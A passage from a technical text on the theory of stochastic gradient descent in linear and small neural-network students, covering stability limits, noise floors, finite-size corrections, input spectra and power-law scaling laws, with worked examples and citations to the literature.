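Exact results at finite N confirm the factor. For equal variances, Bordelon and Mori's recursion for the average error contains the term η²(N + B + 1)/(BN²) per update, where the equation above implies η²/(BN). With N = 1,000 and B = 10, the two terms differ by 1.1%. Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, derive a stability limit of 2BN/(N + B + 1) in the present units, which is 19.8 in this example instead of 2B = 20. Their noise floor reduces to the one above when N is much larger than B. At B = N, the exact limit is about half of 2B, and for larger batches it levels off at 2N, the limit for gradient descent on the average error.

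Small batches reduce the number of updates needed, but not the number of examples. One update with a batch of B and learning rate Bη has the same effect on the average error as B single-example updates with rate η. With σ² = 0.1, a batch of 10 at learning rate 1 has the same floor as single examples at rate 0.1, which is 0.0026, and reaches it after the same number of examples. The batch is still useful because a computer can process its ten examples in parallel.

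Increasing the batch size can therefore replace lowering the learning rate. If η stays at 1, the greedy schedule corresponds to a batch size of 1 + σ²/(2ε). For σ² = 0.1, this grows from about 1 at the start to 11 when ε reaches 0.005. Bordelon and Mori find a similar equivalence for unequal variances. Growing the batch at the highest stable learning rate reaches the same error as lowering the learning rate, with the same number of examples.

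Mignacco and Mori optimised the batch size for a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted ones. Each batch consisted of differently corrupted copies of a single clean input. The best schedule increased the number of copies throughout training. With an average of five copies per update, this schedule reduced the mean squared error by up to 10% compared with using five copies in every update, for the same total number of copies.

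### Momentum as a larger learning rate

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous weight change to each new one. Each correction therefore changes the weights at full strength first, then at strength β, then β², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − β) times the original correction. With β = 0.9, the total is ten times the original, and most of it arrives within about 20 updates. For a student with 1,000 weights, t advances by only 0.02 in that time, so the delay hardly matters, and the student learns as if it had no momentum and a learning rate of η/(1 − β).

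This rescaling applies to the stability limit and the noise floor as well as to the speed. With β = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.05 gives the same noise floor as 0.5 without momentum. Training is stable only if η stays below 0.2. Adding this much momentum to a student that trains well at η = 0.5 raises the effective rate to 5, and the error diverges.

Paquette and Paquette (2021), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum Methods on Large-scale, Quadratic Models*, tested the equivalence on linear regression with 500 weights and 1,000 examples. They ran SGD with momentum 3,000 times at different values of β, adjusting the step size to keep the effective rate constant. After 50 passes through the data, the final losses matched the prediction for plain SGD except when 1/(1 − β) was close to the number of examples. These runs reused a fixed training set, which changes the stability limit and the noise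 floor but not the rescaling by 1/(1 − β).

Everett and Paquette reach the same conclusion for fresh examples and show where the equivalence ends. Their update rule multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, so their learning rate is already the effective one. At small batch sizes, the stability limit for this rate barely depends on β. Momentum changes the course of learning only if its memory of 1/(1 − β) updates is comparable to the student's learning time of about N/η updates, where η is the effective rate. The best memory length is roughly a quarter of that time. For N = 1,000 and η = 1, this is 250 updates, or β = 0.996. Near this value, momentum can reach a given noise floor up to about twice as fast as plain SGD.

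## Why one run follows the average, and what happens in small networks

A single run of a large student follows the equations for R, Q and ε because the student's progress is the sum of many small changes, whose random fluctuations largely cancel. This effect is called self-averaging.

For a student with noiseless labels and η = 1, one update multiplies the error by about 1 − z²/N when N is large, where z is the component of the new input along the line that joins the student's weights to the teacher's. For Gaussian inputs, z has mean 0 and variance 1. The average of z² is then 1 and its standard deviation is 1.4, so the effect of any one update is unpredictable. Over n updates, the expected reduction adds up to n/N, while the random part grows only to √(2n)/N, which is a fraction √(2/n) of the expected reduction.

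While t advances by 0.1, a student with 1,000 weights makes 100 updates, and the fraction is 14%. A student with 100,000 weights makes 10,000 updates, each with a hundredth of the effect, so the expected reduction is the same, but the fraction is only 1.4%.

The relative scatter of the error over a whole run at learning rate η is about η(2 − η)√(2t/N). For N = 1,000, η = 1 and t = 3, this is 7.7%, which explains the simulation's range of 0.023 to 0.027 given earlier.

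### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Goldt and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem for two-layer networks. For any fixed training time T, the expected distance between a run's order parameters and the solution of the differential equations is at most C(T)/√N at every update up to T. The constant C(T) does not depend on N, so quadrupling N halves the bound.

The proof rests on two estimates for a single update. The average change in the order parameters agrees with the differential equations up to an error of order N^(−3/2), and the variance of the change is at most of order 1/N². A run up to time T has NT updates, so the systematic errors add up to at most order 1/√N. The variances add up to order 1/N, so the random part is also typically of order 1/√N.

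The constant C(T) may grow quickly with T, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a student that trains forever. It also assumes Gaussian inputs with independent components, a fixed number of hidden units, and an activation function that is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives. A linear unit isn't bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover linear students, and a proof for them would have to be different. In simulations, Goldt and colleagues still found that linear students with 784 inputs reached the noise floor they had calculated.

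### An exact recursion for the linear student

The exact finite-N factor that served above to check the 1,000-weight example comes from a short calculation for Gaussian inputs. Write v = w − w* for the vector from the teacher's weights to the student's, and use the step size γ = η/N. Without label noise, an update subtracts γ(x·v)x from v, so the squared length of v changes by

−2γ(x·v)² + γ²(x·v)²(x·x).

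The average of (x·v)² is |v|². For the second term, split x·x into z², the part along v, and the squares of the N − 1 components at right angles to v. The part along v contributes the average of z⁴, which is 3 for a Gaussian, and each of the others contributes 1. The total is N + 2, so each update multiplies the mean error by

1 − 2γ + (N + 2)γ².

Werfel and colleagues checked this factor against simulations of a linear network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, and the average of 100 runs agreed with the theory. Engineers use the same least-mean-squares (LMS) rule in adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to a signal as it arrives. In *Convergence Analysis of LMS Filters with Uncorrelated Gaussian Data*, Feuer and Weinstein also derived exact expressions for the rule's final error.

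Label noise adds Nγ²σ²/2 to the mean error at every update. Substituting γ = η/N and multiplying the change per update by N gives the change per unit of t:

−η(2 − η)ε + η²σ²/2 + 2η²ε/N.

The first two terms are the differential equation, and the third vanishes as N grows.

For small N, the third term lowers the stability limit. The mean error converges only if γ is below 2/(N + 2), whereas the infinite-N equation gives 2/N.

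| N | Exact limit on γ | Infinite-N limit on γ | Exact limit on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0909 | 0.1 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.001996 | 0.002 | 1.996 |

With 20 weights and γ = 0.095, the infinite-N equation predicts that the error decays slowly. In the exact calculation, the mean error instead grows by a factor of 1.0086 per update, reaching about 5,000 times its starting value after 1,000 updates. At N = 20 and η = 1, the noise floor is also 11% higher, at σ²/1.8 instead of σ²/2.

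Showing that single runs follow the exact mean also requires the variance of the error. The same method gives this variance through a recursion for the square of the error, which involves moments of the inputs up to the eighth. For large N and noiseless labels, the relative variance of the error at time t is about 2η²(2 − η)²t/N. This vanishes as N grows, so a single run approaches the mean curve, and the proof doesn't need to assume boundedness.

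Collins–Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, prove a much more general theorem that also allows correlated inputs and noisy labels. The student's error stays within roughly 1/√N of a deterministic curve at every update, for up to about N log N updates. The probability that it strays further falls faster than any power of N. Like the bound for two-layer networks, this one weakens as the training time t grows, in this case exponentially. A related theorem covers reused data. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the approach to networks whose output is linear in the input but whose effective weights are products of trained parameters.

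### When the mean error misleads

In very small networks, the mean error can grow without limit while almost every run converges. Suppose that each update multiplied the error by either 3 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.55, so the mean error grows exponentially. But almost every long run contains nearly equal numbers of the two factors, and each pair multiplies the error by 0.3, so the error shrinks. The mean grows because of a few runs in which the factor is 3 much more than half the time.

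SGD on a linear student also multiplies the error by a random factor at each update, so the logarithm of the error is a sum of random terms. Over a long run, that sum is close to the number of updates times the average logarithm of the factor. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The error of a typical run therefore falls at least as fast as the mean error, and it can fall while the mean rises.

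With a single weight, each update multiplies w − w* by 1 − γx², and so multiplies the error by (1 − γx²)², which averages 1 − 2γ + 3γ². This average exceeds 1 when γ is above 2/3, so the mean error diverges.

At γ = 1, the mean error doubles with every update, but an update increases the error only if x is larger than √2 in absolute value, which happens about 16% of the time. The logarithm of the factor by which an update multiplies the error averages −0.83, so in a typical run the error falls to about 43% of its previous value with each update. After 20 updates, the mean error is about a million times its starting value, while the error in a typical run has fallen by a factor of more than ten million. Only about one run in fifty ends with a larger error than it started with.

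Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, with one weight, typical runs converge exactly when the average of ln|1 − γx²| is negative. For Gaussian inputs, this is true up to γ ≈ 2.42, more than three times the limit for the mean. They argue that a criterion based on typical runs is robust to outliers in the data, which strongly affect one based on the mean. They also show that for any learning rate there are data on which typical runs converge and the mean does not.

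Rare runs make the mean error hard to estimate by simulation. *On the learning mechanism of adaptive filters* reports that learning curves averaged over many runs of a one-weight filter can converge even when the theory for the mean predicts divergence. The averaged curves also converge at two rates, slower at first and faster later. A finite sample of runs should produce this pattern, because early in training it includes some of the runs that dominate the mean. Later, those runs are so rare that the sample probably contains none, and the average falls at closer to the typical rate.

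With noisy labels, the rare runs never disappear, because the noise keeps adding new error. For a one-weight student with γ between 2/3 and 2.42, the weight settles into a fixed distribution with infinite variance. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) attributes such heavy tails to the random factor that multiplies the weights at each update. They can arise even if the data have no extreme values.

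The difference between mean and typical behaviour shrinks quickly as the student's number of weights, N, grows. After 100 noiseless updates with N = 20 and η = 1, the mean error is 1.0% of its starting value and the typical error is about 0.8%, while the infinite-N formula gives 0.67%. For large N, the two stability limits on η differ by about 24/N², which is negligible at N = 1,000.

### How large is large enough?

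Physicists worked out corrections for finite N in the 1990s. In *Learning in large linear perceptrons*, Sollich studied linear students trained to convergence on a fixed set of examples, and calculated the part of their final error that is proportional to 1/N. He expressed the result as a critical size, which N must greatly exceed for the infinite-N formula to be accurate. The critical size is below 5 when α, the number of examples per weight, is less than 0.8 or more than 1.72. It rises as α gets closer to 1, and his bounds are 10 at α = 0.9 and 39 at α = 1.1. Sollich concluded that infinite-N results can apply to students with a few tens or hundreds of weights, in contrast to a "widespread suspicion among non-physicists" that they require something like 10²³.

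Hidden units can greatly increase the number of inputs, N, needed to keep finite-size corrections small. In *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996) calculated these corrections for online learning with a small learning rate η. In their example, a student with two nonlinear hidden units learns from a teacher with one. Keeping the correction to the error below 10% required N to be above 25η when the student's two units started with clearly different weights, and above 50,000η when they started almost alike. At η = 0.1, that is at least 3 inputs in the first case and more than 5,000 in the second.

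The cause is specialisation. Nearly identical hidden units receive nearly identical updates, so the error stays on a plateau until a small difference between them grows. In a finite network, random fluctuations contribute to that difference and change when the plateau ends. Barber and colleagues removed the plateau and most of the finite-size correction by adding a term to the training error that favours a fixed ordering of the units by length. A single linear unit has no plateau of this kind, and below the stability limit its dynamics do not amplify small deviations from the mean curve.

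A small learning rate can make up for a small N. Without label noise, a student with 20 weights and η = 0.01 needs about 3,000 updates to reach 5% of its initial error, and its final error scatters by about 7.7%. A student with 1,000 weights and η = 1 needs the same number of updates and has the same scatter. In both cases, each change is small and there are thousands to average over. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) reports a similar result for two-layer networks, where the differential equations also match simulations in low dimensions if the steps are small enough.

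### Which assumptions about the inputs matter

The exact recursion does not need Gaussian inputs. Suppose that the components of x are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment m, which is the average of the fourth power. The derivation then gives the factor

1 − 2γ + (N − 1 + m)γ²,

whatever the current weights are. A Gaussian has m = 3. For components that are always +1 or −1, m = 1, and the limit on γ is exactly 2/N.

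Inputs that are usually zero can have a much larger m. If each component is 0 with probability 99% and otherwise +10 or −10, its variance is still 1, but m is 100. With 20 weights, the limit on γ falls from 0.091 to 0.017. With 1,000 weights, the limit on η is 1.82, and it again approaches 2 as N grows. If the fourth moment is infinite, the mean error is infinite after a single update at any learning rate, although a typical run may still do well. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model training, credits Défossez and Bach (2015) with showing that a fourth moment of the data sets the stability limit for the mean.

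For nonlinear students, the shape of the input distribution matters more, because their updates depend on the whole distribution of the local fields. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, prove that the limiting differential equations still depend only on the mean and variance of the input components, provided that these components are independent and have enough finite moments, and that neither the teacher's weights nor the student's initial weights are concentrated on a few components. They give a counterexample for phase retrieval, where the labels do not reveal the sign of the teacher's output. A student whose initial weights are concentrated on a few components follows a different curve from the one for Gaussian inputs, even in the limit of large N. They also show that the random fluctuations around a fixed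 point, unlike the curve itself, can depend on further details of the input distribution.

Independence between components is harder to give up, and a lack of correlation is not enough. Suppose that each input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random overall strength, as if photographs varied in contrast, and that the square of the strength is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The components are still uncorrelated and have variance 1. But x·x/N is now close to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, and strong inputs produce both larger errors and larger steps. The error equation becomes

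dε/dt = −η(2 − 1.25η)ε + η²σ²/2.

A large student still follows a deterministic curve, but the stability limit is 1.6 instead of 2, and increasing N does not restore it to 2. Collins-Woodfin and Paquette exclude such inputs by requiring quantities like x·x to stay close to their averages.

Inputs with a nonzero mean also change the curve. If every component has mean 0.1 and variance 1, the average squared projection of an input onto a typical direction is still about 1. Along the direction in which all components are equal, it is 1 + 0.01N, or 11 for a student with 1,000 weights. The student corrects errors along that direction much faster than along any other, so R and Q alone no longer determine how the error changes. Subtracting the mean from the inputs removes the problem.

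## Inputs with unequal variances: learning direction by direction

Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so photographs differ much more in their overall brightness than in the contrast between two adjacent pixels. A linear student learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary more.

We rotate the coordinates to the principal directions of the inputs, so that the components of x are uncorrelated. Component k has variance λ_k, and the list of these variances is the input spectrum. (The subscript distinguishes λ_k from the student's local field λ.) Unless stated otherwise, the average variance is 1, so the λ_k add up to N. We assume the inputs are Gaussian, which makes the rotated components independent.

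### Why R and Q no longer suffice

Let v_k be the difference between the student's and the teacher's weights along direction k. The generalisation error is now

ε = (1/2N) Σ λ_k v_k²,

where the sum runs over all N directions. A wrong weight matters only in proportion to the variance of its input, and R and Q contain no information about where the wrong weights are. Suppose that two students each have the teacher's weights plus a mistake of the same length, at right angles to the teacher. Their R and Q are equal. But if one mistake lies in directions of variance 1.9 and the other in directions of variance 0.1, the first student's error is 19 times the second's.

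Weighting each term of R and Q by λ_k gives the right error but, as with a fixed training set, starts a chain of new averages. Here, the averages are weighted by ever higher powers of λ_k. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, end the chain with the Cayley–Hamilton theorem. If the spectrum contains L distinct variances, the theorem expresses the L-th power of the covariance matrix in terms of lower powers, so L versions of R and L versions of Q are enough. Using an approximation to stop the chain earlier is risky, since Valeyre finds that it leads to ill-conditioned or singular equations. Following each direction separately is simpler.

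### One equation for each direction

Without label noise, an update changes v_k by −γ(x·v)x_k, where γ = η/N is the step size. Squaring the new v_k produces the term γ²x_k²(x·v)². For Gaussian inputs, the average of x_k²(x·v)² is 2Nελ_k + 2λ_k²v_k². Writing u_k for the average of v_k² over many runs, and adding the label noise, we get

u_k → (1 − 2γλ_k + 2γ²λ_k²) u_k + Nγ²λ_k (2ε + σ²).

The products v_j v_k of different directions drop out of the averages, so these N equations are closed. The factor in front of u_k shrinks the old error. The last term is the gradient noise from earlier. Errors in every direction contribute to it, which *SGD in the Large* (2021) describes as a redistribution of error among the directions. This term couples the directions only through ε.

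*Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives the same recursion for mini-batches. As the batch grows, the coupling disappears and the student learns each direction independently, as it would by gradient descent on the average error.

If no direction carries a sizeable fraction of the total variance, the term 2γ²λ_k² becomes negligible for large N, and

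du_k/dt = −2ηλ_k u_k + η²λ_k (2ε + σ²).

Both terms are proportional to λ_k, so a strong direction loses its old error quickly and also picks up new error quickly. The two effects balance at u_k = η(ε + σ²/2), which is the same for every direction. In a long run with noisy labels, the weights along strong and weak directions therefore end up equally inaccurate, although those along strong directions reach that state much sooner.

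### Forgetting and remembered noise

Solving for each u_k in terms of the past values of ε, and adding up the results, replaces the N equations with one:

ε(t) = F(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s) (ε(s) + σ²/2) ds,

F(t) = (1/2N) Σ λ_k u_k(0) e^(−2ηλ_k t),

K(τ) = (η²/N) Σ λ_k² e^(−2ηλ_k τ).

This is a Volterra equation, meaning that the unknown function also appears inside an integral over its own past. F is what remains of the initial error, which decays at its own rate in each direction. The integral contains the noise accumulated since the start of training. At each earlier time s, the updates added noise in proportion to the squared error on noisy labels, and K(t − s) is the fraction of that noise that still affects the output at time t. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022) describes K as the noise produced by the algorithm itself. Without K, the equation would describe gradient flow.

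The theorem of Collins-Woodfin and Paquette mentioned earlier leads to this equation for any covariance matrix whose largest eigenvalue stays bounded as N grows. Their risk includes the noise in the test labels, so it equals ε + σ²/2. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, derive Volterra equations of the same kind using a different method, described in the next section. With equal variances, K is η²e^(−2ητ), and differentiating the Volterra equation gives the error equation from the earlier sections.

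The area under K is the total later error caused by one unit of present error. It equals η/2 times the average variance, which is η/2 here. Disturbances die out when this area is below 1, so the stability limit is η = 2 whatever the shape of the spectrum. The noise floor is also unchanged, at ησ²/(4 − 2η). For large N and bounded λ_k, the spectrum affects only the course of learning between the start and the floor.

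That course can be more complicated than an exponential. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that with strong label noise the error can pass through a local maximum. This happens, for example, if the student starts with accurate weights in the strong directions and poor ones in the weak directions. Noise quickly corrupts the strong weights and raises the error, which falls later as the weak weights improve.

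### Fast early progress, slow late progress

Take N = 1,000 and give half of the directions a variance of 1.9 and the other half a variance of 0.1. The average is still 1. The student starts at zero, the teacher's squared weights average 1 in both halves, the labels are noiseless, and η = 1. Let A and B be the averages of u_k over the strong and the weak directions. Then ε = 0.475A + 0.025B, and the equations of motion become

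dA/dt = −1.995A + 0.095B,

dB/dt = 0.095A − 0.195B.

Solving them gives

ε(t) = 0.448e^(−2t) + 0.052e^(−0.19t).

| Examples | A (strong) | B (weak) | ε | ε with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.174 | 0.861 | 0.104 | 0.184 |
| 2,000 | 0.055 | 0.717 | 0.044 | 0.068 |
| 3,000 | 0.034 | 0.594 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 0.021 | 0.406 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.157 | 0.008 | 0.00002 |

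At first this student does better than one trained on inputs with equal variances, because 95% of its initial error lies in directions that it learns quickly. It falls behind between 2,000 and 3,000 examples, and needs about 20,800 to reduce its error to 0.001, compared with 6,200 for equal variances.

The column for A shows the coupling. Without the noise term, A would be about 6 × 10⁻⁹ after 5,000 examples, but it is 0.021, and the strong directions still account for half the error. Mistakes in the weak weights keep disturbing the strong ones, so A can fall only as fast as B does.

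Unequal variances also change the best learning rate. With equal variances and no label noise, raising η from 1 to 1.5 slows the decay by a quarter. Here the same increase speeds up the late decay by a third, from 0.19 to 0.26 per unit of t, because the weak directions benefit from larger steps.

### The critical step size

The limit η = 2 assumed that no direction carries much of the total variance. To drop that assumption, we return to the exact recursion and add up everything that one unit of error causes later. Through direction k it adds γ²λ_k² to the error right away, and each later update multiplies this contribution by 1 − 2γλ_k + 2γ²λ_k². The geometric series sums to γλ_k/(2(1 − γλ_k)), provided that γλ_k is below 1. Over all directions, the total is

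S = Σ γλ_k / (2(1 − γλ_k)).

The mean error converges if S is below 1 and diverges if S is above 1. As γ rises from 0 towards 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest variance, S rises from 0 to infinity, so S equals 1 at exactly one critical step size. If all variances are 1, the condition S = 1 becomes Nγ = 2(1 − γ), which gives γ = 2/(N + 2), the exact limit found earlier. The noise floor is (σ²/2)·S/(1 − S), so it grows without bound as γ approaches the critical value.

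This condition is the main result of Valeyre's paper, which treats a linear student and teacher with independent Gaussian inputs of arbitrary variances. Valeyre's step sizes are half of γ because they multiply the gradient of the whole squared error, while this reference uses half the squared error. The figures below are already doubled. The proof writes the N error equations as a matrix, the sum of a diagonal part and a rank-one coupling, and shows that its largest eigenvalue passes 1 exactly when S does. Valeyre notes that engineers working on adaptive filters had found the same condition in the early 1980s. The paper adds what the condition implies about the role of the spectrum.

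The critical step size always lies between two simple bounds:

2/(Σλ_k + 2λ₁) ≤ γ_c < 2/Σλ_k.

The learning-rate limit for SGD therefore depends mainly on the total variance. The limit for gradient descent on the average error is 2/λ₁, which depends only on the largest variance. This is larger than the SGD limit by a factor of roughly Σλ_k/λ₁, the effective rank. The effective rank equals N when all variances are equal and can be far smaller when a few directions dominate.

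When the average variance is 1, the lower bound is η = 2/(1 + 2p), where p is the strongest direction's share of the total variance. If one of 1,000 directions carries half of the variance and the others share the rest equally, solving S = 1 gives a limit of η = 1.17 instead of 2. If one direction carries all the variance, the limit is 2/3, as for a student with a single weight.

Valeyre checked the formulas by simulating a student with ten inputs, whose standard deviations fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.1. The effective rank is 3.85 and the critical γ is 0.381, more than twice the critical value of 0.167 for ten inputs with variance 1. The label noise had variance 1, and Valeyre averaged 40,000 runs for each of four step sizes. At γ = 0.40, just above the critical value, the error diverged. The error fell faster at γ = 0.2 than at γ = 0.1 but levelled off at a higher value, so the two curves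 crossed. In Valeyre's model, whose outputs lack the factor 1/√N, the squared weight errors initially sum to 10, and the exact formula gives final sums of 0.66 for γ = 0.1 and 1.96 for γ = 0.2.

The number of weights affects the critical γ much less when the spectrum falls steeply. Suppose that λ_k = 1/k^a, so the largest variance is 1 and each added input increases the total variance. With 1,000 inputs, the critical γ is 0.002 for a = 0, about 0.25 for a = 1 and about 0.61 for a = 2. For a = 2, it is nearly the same for any N of at least 100.

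Weak inputs are still learned slowly. With any stable constant step size, the slowest part of the error takes more than Σλ_k/(4λ_min) updates to shrink by a factor of e, where λ_min is the smallest variance. For a = 2 and 1,000 inputs, that is over 400,000 updates.

The effective rank, r, also determines how much a larger batch can raise the limit on the learning rate. When the largest variance is 1, Valeyre's lower bound on this limit for batches of B examples is 2B/(r + B + 1). For a = 2, r is about 1.64, so a batch of ten raises the limit from 0.61 to at least 1.58. Larger batches can add little more, because the limit can never exceed 2. When the variances are equal, r is N, so the limit levels off only at much larger batches.

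All these limits concern the mean error. In very small networks, as shown earlier, typical runs can converge even when the mean error diverges. A student with many inputs but an effective rank near 1 probably behaves the same way, because its error depends on only a few random numbers per update.

### Power-law learning curves

Two variances produce two exponentials, and a spectrum with many different variances produces a sum of many, which can look like a power law over a long stretch of training. To derive the power law, let λ_k fall as k^(−a) and direction k's share of the initial error fall as k^(−b), with a and b both larger than 1. The roles of a and b here are swapped from those in the earlier discussion of Bordelon and Mori's learning-rate schedules.

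While SGD noise is negligible, the share of direction k shrinks after n updates by the factor e^(−2γλ_k n). This is close to 0 where 2γλ_k n is large and close to 1 where it is small. The boundary lies near

k* = (2γλ₁n)^(1/a).

The student has learned the directions before k* and hardly started on those beyond it. The remaining error is the sum of k^(−b) over all k above k*, which is proportional to k*^(−(b−1)). Substituting k* gives

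ε ∝ n^(−(b−1)/a).

Suppose that a = b = 2 and 2γλ₁ = 0.1. After 1,000 updates, k* is 10 and 5.4% of the initial error is left. After 100,000 updates, k* is 100 and 0.54% is left. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many updates, whereas with equal variances each tenfold reduction takes the same number of additional updates. With N directions, the power law holds only until k* reaches N, after roughly N^a/(2γλ₁) updates. The error then decays exponentially, at a rate set by the weakest direction.

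If the teacher's weights have the same typical size in every direction, b equals a and the exponent is (a − 1)/a. Worschech and Rosenow find this law and compare it with simulations of a student with 256 inputs and a = 1.75, for which the exponent is 0.43. They average the simulations over five random starts, which is necessary because steep spectra weaken self-averaging. When a is above 1, the strongest direction carries a fixed share of the total variance however large N is, so weighted averages over the teacher's weights differ from one random teacher to the next even in the thermodynamic limit.

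### When noise changes the exponent

SGD noise often changes only the height of the curve. If F falls slowly enough, the noise multiplies F late in training by 1/(1 − S), which raises both figures in the example above by about 4%. When b is larger than 2a, the noise changes the exponent. Almost all of the teacher's signal then lies in the strongest directions, and the student would learn it very quickly by gradient descent on the average error. But the large early errors add noise in every direction, including weak ones in which the student had almost nothing to learn. The noise in direction k adds to the error in proportion to λ_k², or k^(−2a), and the student then has to unlearn that noise.

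The noise therefore acts like a task with b = 2a, and the error falls as n^(−(2−1/a)) whatever the true b. For a = 2 and b = 5, the exponent is 1.5 instead of 2. Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky (2022), in *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions*, call the two cases signal-dominated and noise-dominated. They find that negative momentum, which subtracts part of the previous weight change from the new one, can speed up learning in the noise-dominated case but not in the signal-dominated case.

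Label noise is more damaging because it never fades. In Bordelon and Mori's analysis, the error at a constant learning rate η is the sum of a part that falls as (ηn)^(−(b−1)/a) and a floor proportional to η. Longer runs therefore need smaller learning rates. With the best constant rate for each run length, the error falls as n^(−(b−1)/(a+b−1)). For a = b = 2, label noise lowers the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3.

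These exponents rely on the Gaussian assumption, or something close to it. Velikanov and colleagues show that two problems with identical spectra can have different SGD curves, because the noise in each direction depends on finer details of the inputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan prove that the Gaussian formula, with an adjusted batch size, is an upper bound for inputs with well-behaved fourth moments. They also find the formula accurate on image data.

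### Neural scaling laws: what the model reproduces and what it assumes

Neural scaling laws describe the empirical finding that the error of large networks falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) credits Hestness and colleagues with documenting them across many domains in 2017. The linear student reproduces the dependence on data directly, because n is also the number of examples in online learning.

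It reproduces a law for model size if the student trains only its M strongest directions. The error then levels off at the contribution from the teacher's remaining directions, which is proportional to M^(−(b−1)). This exponent is a times the exponent for training time. Worschech and Rosenow confirm the law in simulations with b = a. Their formula also matches a student trained on real images labeled by a linear teacher, where the images' spectrum has an a of about 1.3. As in large networks, more training does not help a student that has reached the limit of its size, and extra weights do not help one that has seen too few examples.

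When computation is limited, it is best to balance the two errors, which requires M to grow as n^(1/a). If each update takes computation proportional to M, the total computation C is proportional to nM, and the best error falls as C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)). For a = b = 2, using 1,000 times as much computation cuts the error tenfold, and most of the extra computation should go into more updates.

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, study this trade-off for a student that receives M random mixtures of the inputs instead of the M strongest components. Depending on the exponents, the student's capacity, the distortion from random mixing, or SGD noise determines the best model size. Over a large range of exponents, the best M grows as the square root of the budget. This agrees with the "Chinchilla" rule for language models, under which model size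 and training data should grow in equal proportion. In one set of simulations, with M between 200 and 12,800, they measured an exponent of 0.648 for the error, close to the predicted 0.643. Two ways of fitting the best model size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, compared with the predicted 0.5.

Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, follow the whole course of training in a related model. In random-feature regression, the input first passes through fixed nonlinear functions, called features, and training changes only the weights that combine them. The student is therefore linear in its features, and λ_k is the variance of the k-th feature direction. Kramp and colleagues reuse a fixed set of P examples and add random noise of constant strength to the gradient. They set b = a and split the error into two parts:

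- The part caused by incomplete learning falls at best as (Pt)^(−(a−1)/a), where t is their continuous training time. Data and time enter as a product because their gradient adds up the contributions of all examples. The random composition of a finite training set slows learning further.
- The part caused by the added noise grows as t^(1/a). The noise has the same strength in every direction, but the student corrects it only slowly in the weak ones. As training goes on, noise builds up in more and more of them.

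The total error therefore falls, reaches a minimum and rises again. The best time to stop is inversely proportional to the noise strength and does not depend on P or N, which they confirm in simulations. The minimum error falls as a power of the number of examples, with the same exponent, (a − 1)/a, though corrections for finite N are too large to ignore in their simulations. In online SGD with noisy labels, the noise in each direction is proportional to λ_k and so is weaker in weak directions, which makes the total error level off at a floor instead of growing.

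These models derive power laws for the error by assuming power laws for the data. They do not explain why the variances of natural images or text fall as a power of k, or why the teacher's signal should. A researcher has to measure a and b before the theory can predict an exponent. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* points out that the two assumptions correspond to the capacity and source conditions of kernel regression, an older method that is also linear in fixed features. Because all of these models keep the features fixed, they cannot show whether a network that learns its features would have different exponents.

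A power-law loss curve is also weak evidence that an input spectrum caused it. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, obtain one from inputs with equal variances. Their teacher has many nonlinear hidden units, whose contributions to the output fall as a power law. The student learns each unit abruptly, after a long delay that differs from unit to unit. With enough units, the sudden drops in loss add up to a smooth power law.

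## Training repeatedly on a finite set of examples

Once training reuses examples, the student's weights depend on the training inputs and the online equations no longer hold. The training error can then keep falling while the generalisation error rises.

In this section, the student starts at w = 0 unless stated otherwise and trains on examples drawn at random from the same set of αN. The inputs again have variance 1 in every direction.

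### A chain of overlaps and how to close it

The correlation matrix A of the training inputs has the entries

A_ij = (1/N) Σ x_i x_j,

where the sum runs over the αN training examples. With noiseless labels, an update on a randomly chosen example changes w on average by (η/αN) A(w* − w). Taking the overlap with w* gives

dR/dt = (η/α)(w*·Aw*/N − w·Aw*/N).

The term w*·Aw*/N equals α when N is large. But the equation for w·Aw*/N depends on a similar term in A², whose equation depends on one in A³, and so on without end, which means the equations do not close.

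The online equation for R holds if all the eigenvalues of A equal α, the number of training examples per weight. Their spread relative to α shrinks only slowly as the training set grows. Even at α = 100, they range from 81 to 121.

Sollich and Barber closed the chain in 1996 by packing all the overlaps into one function,

R(t; h) = w·e^(hA)w*/N.

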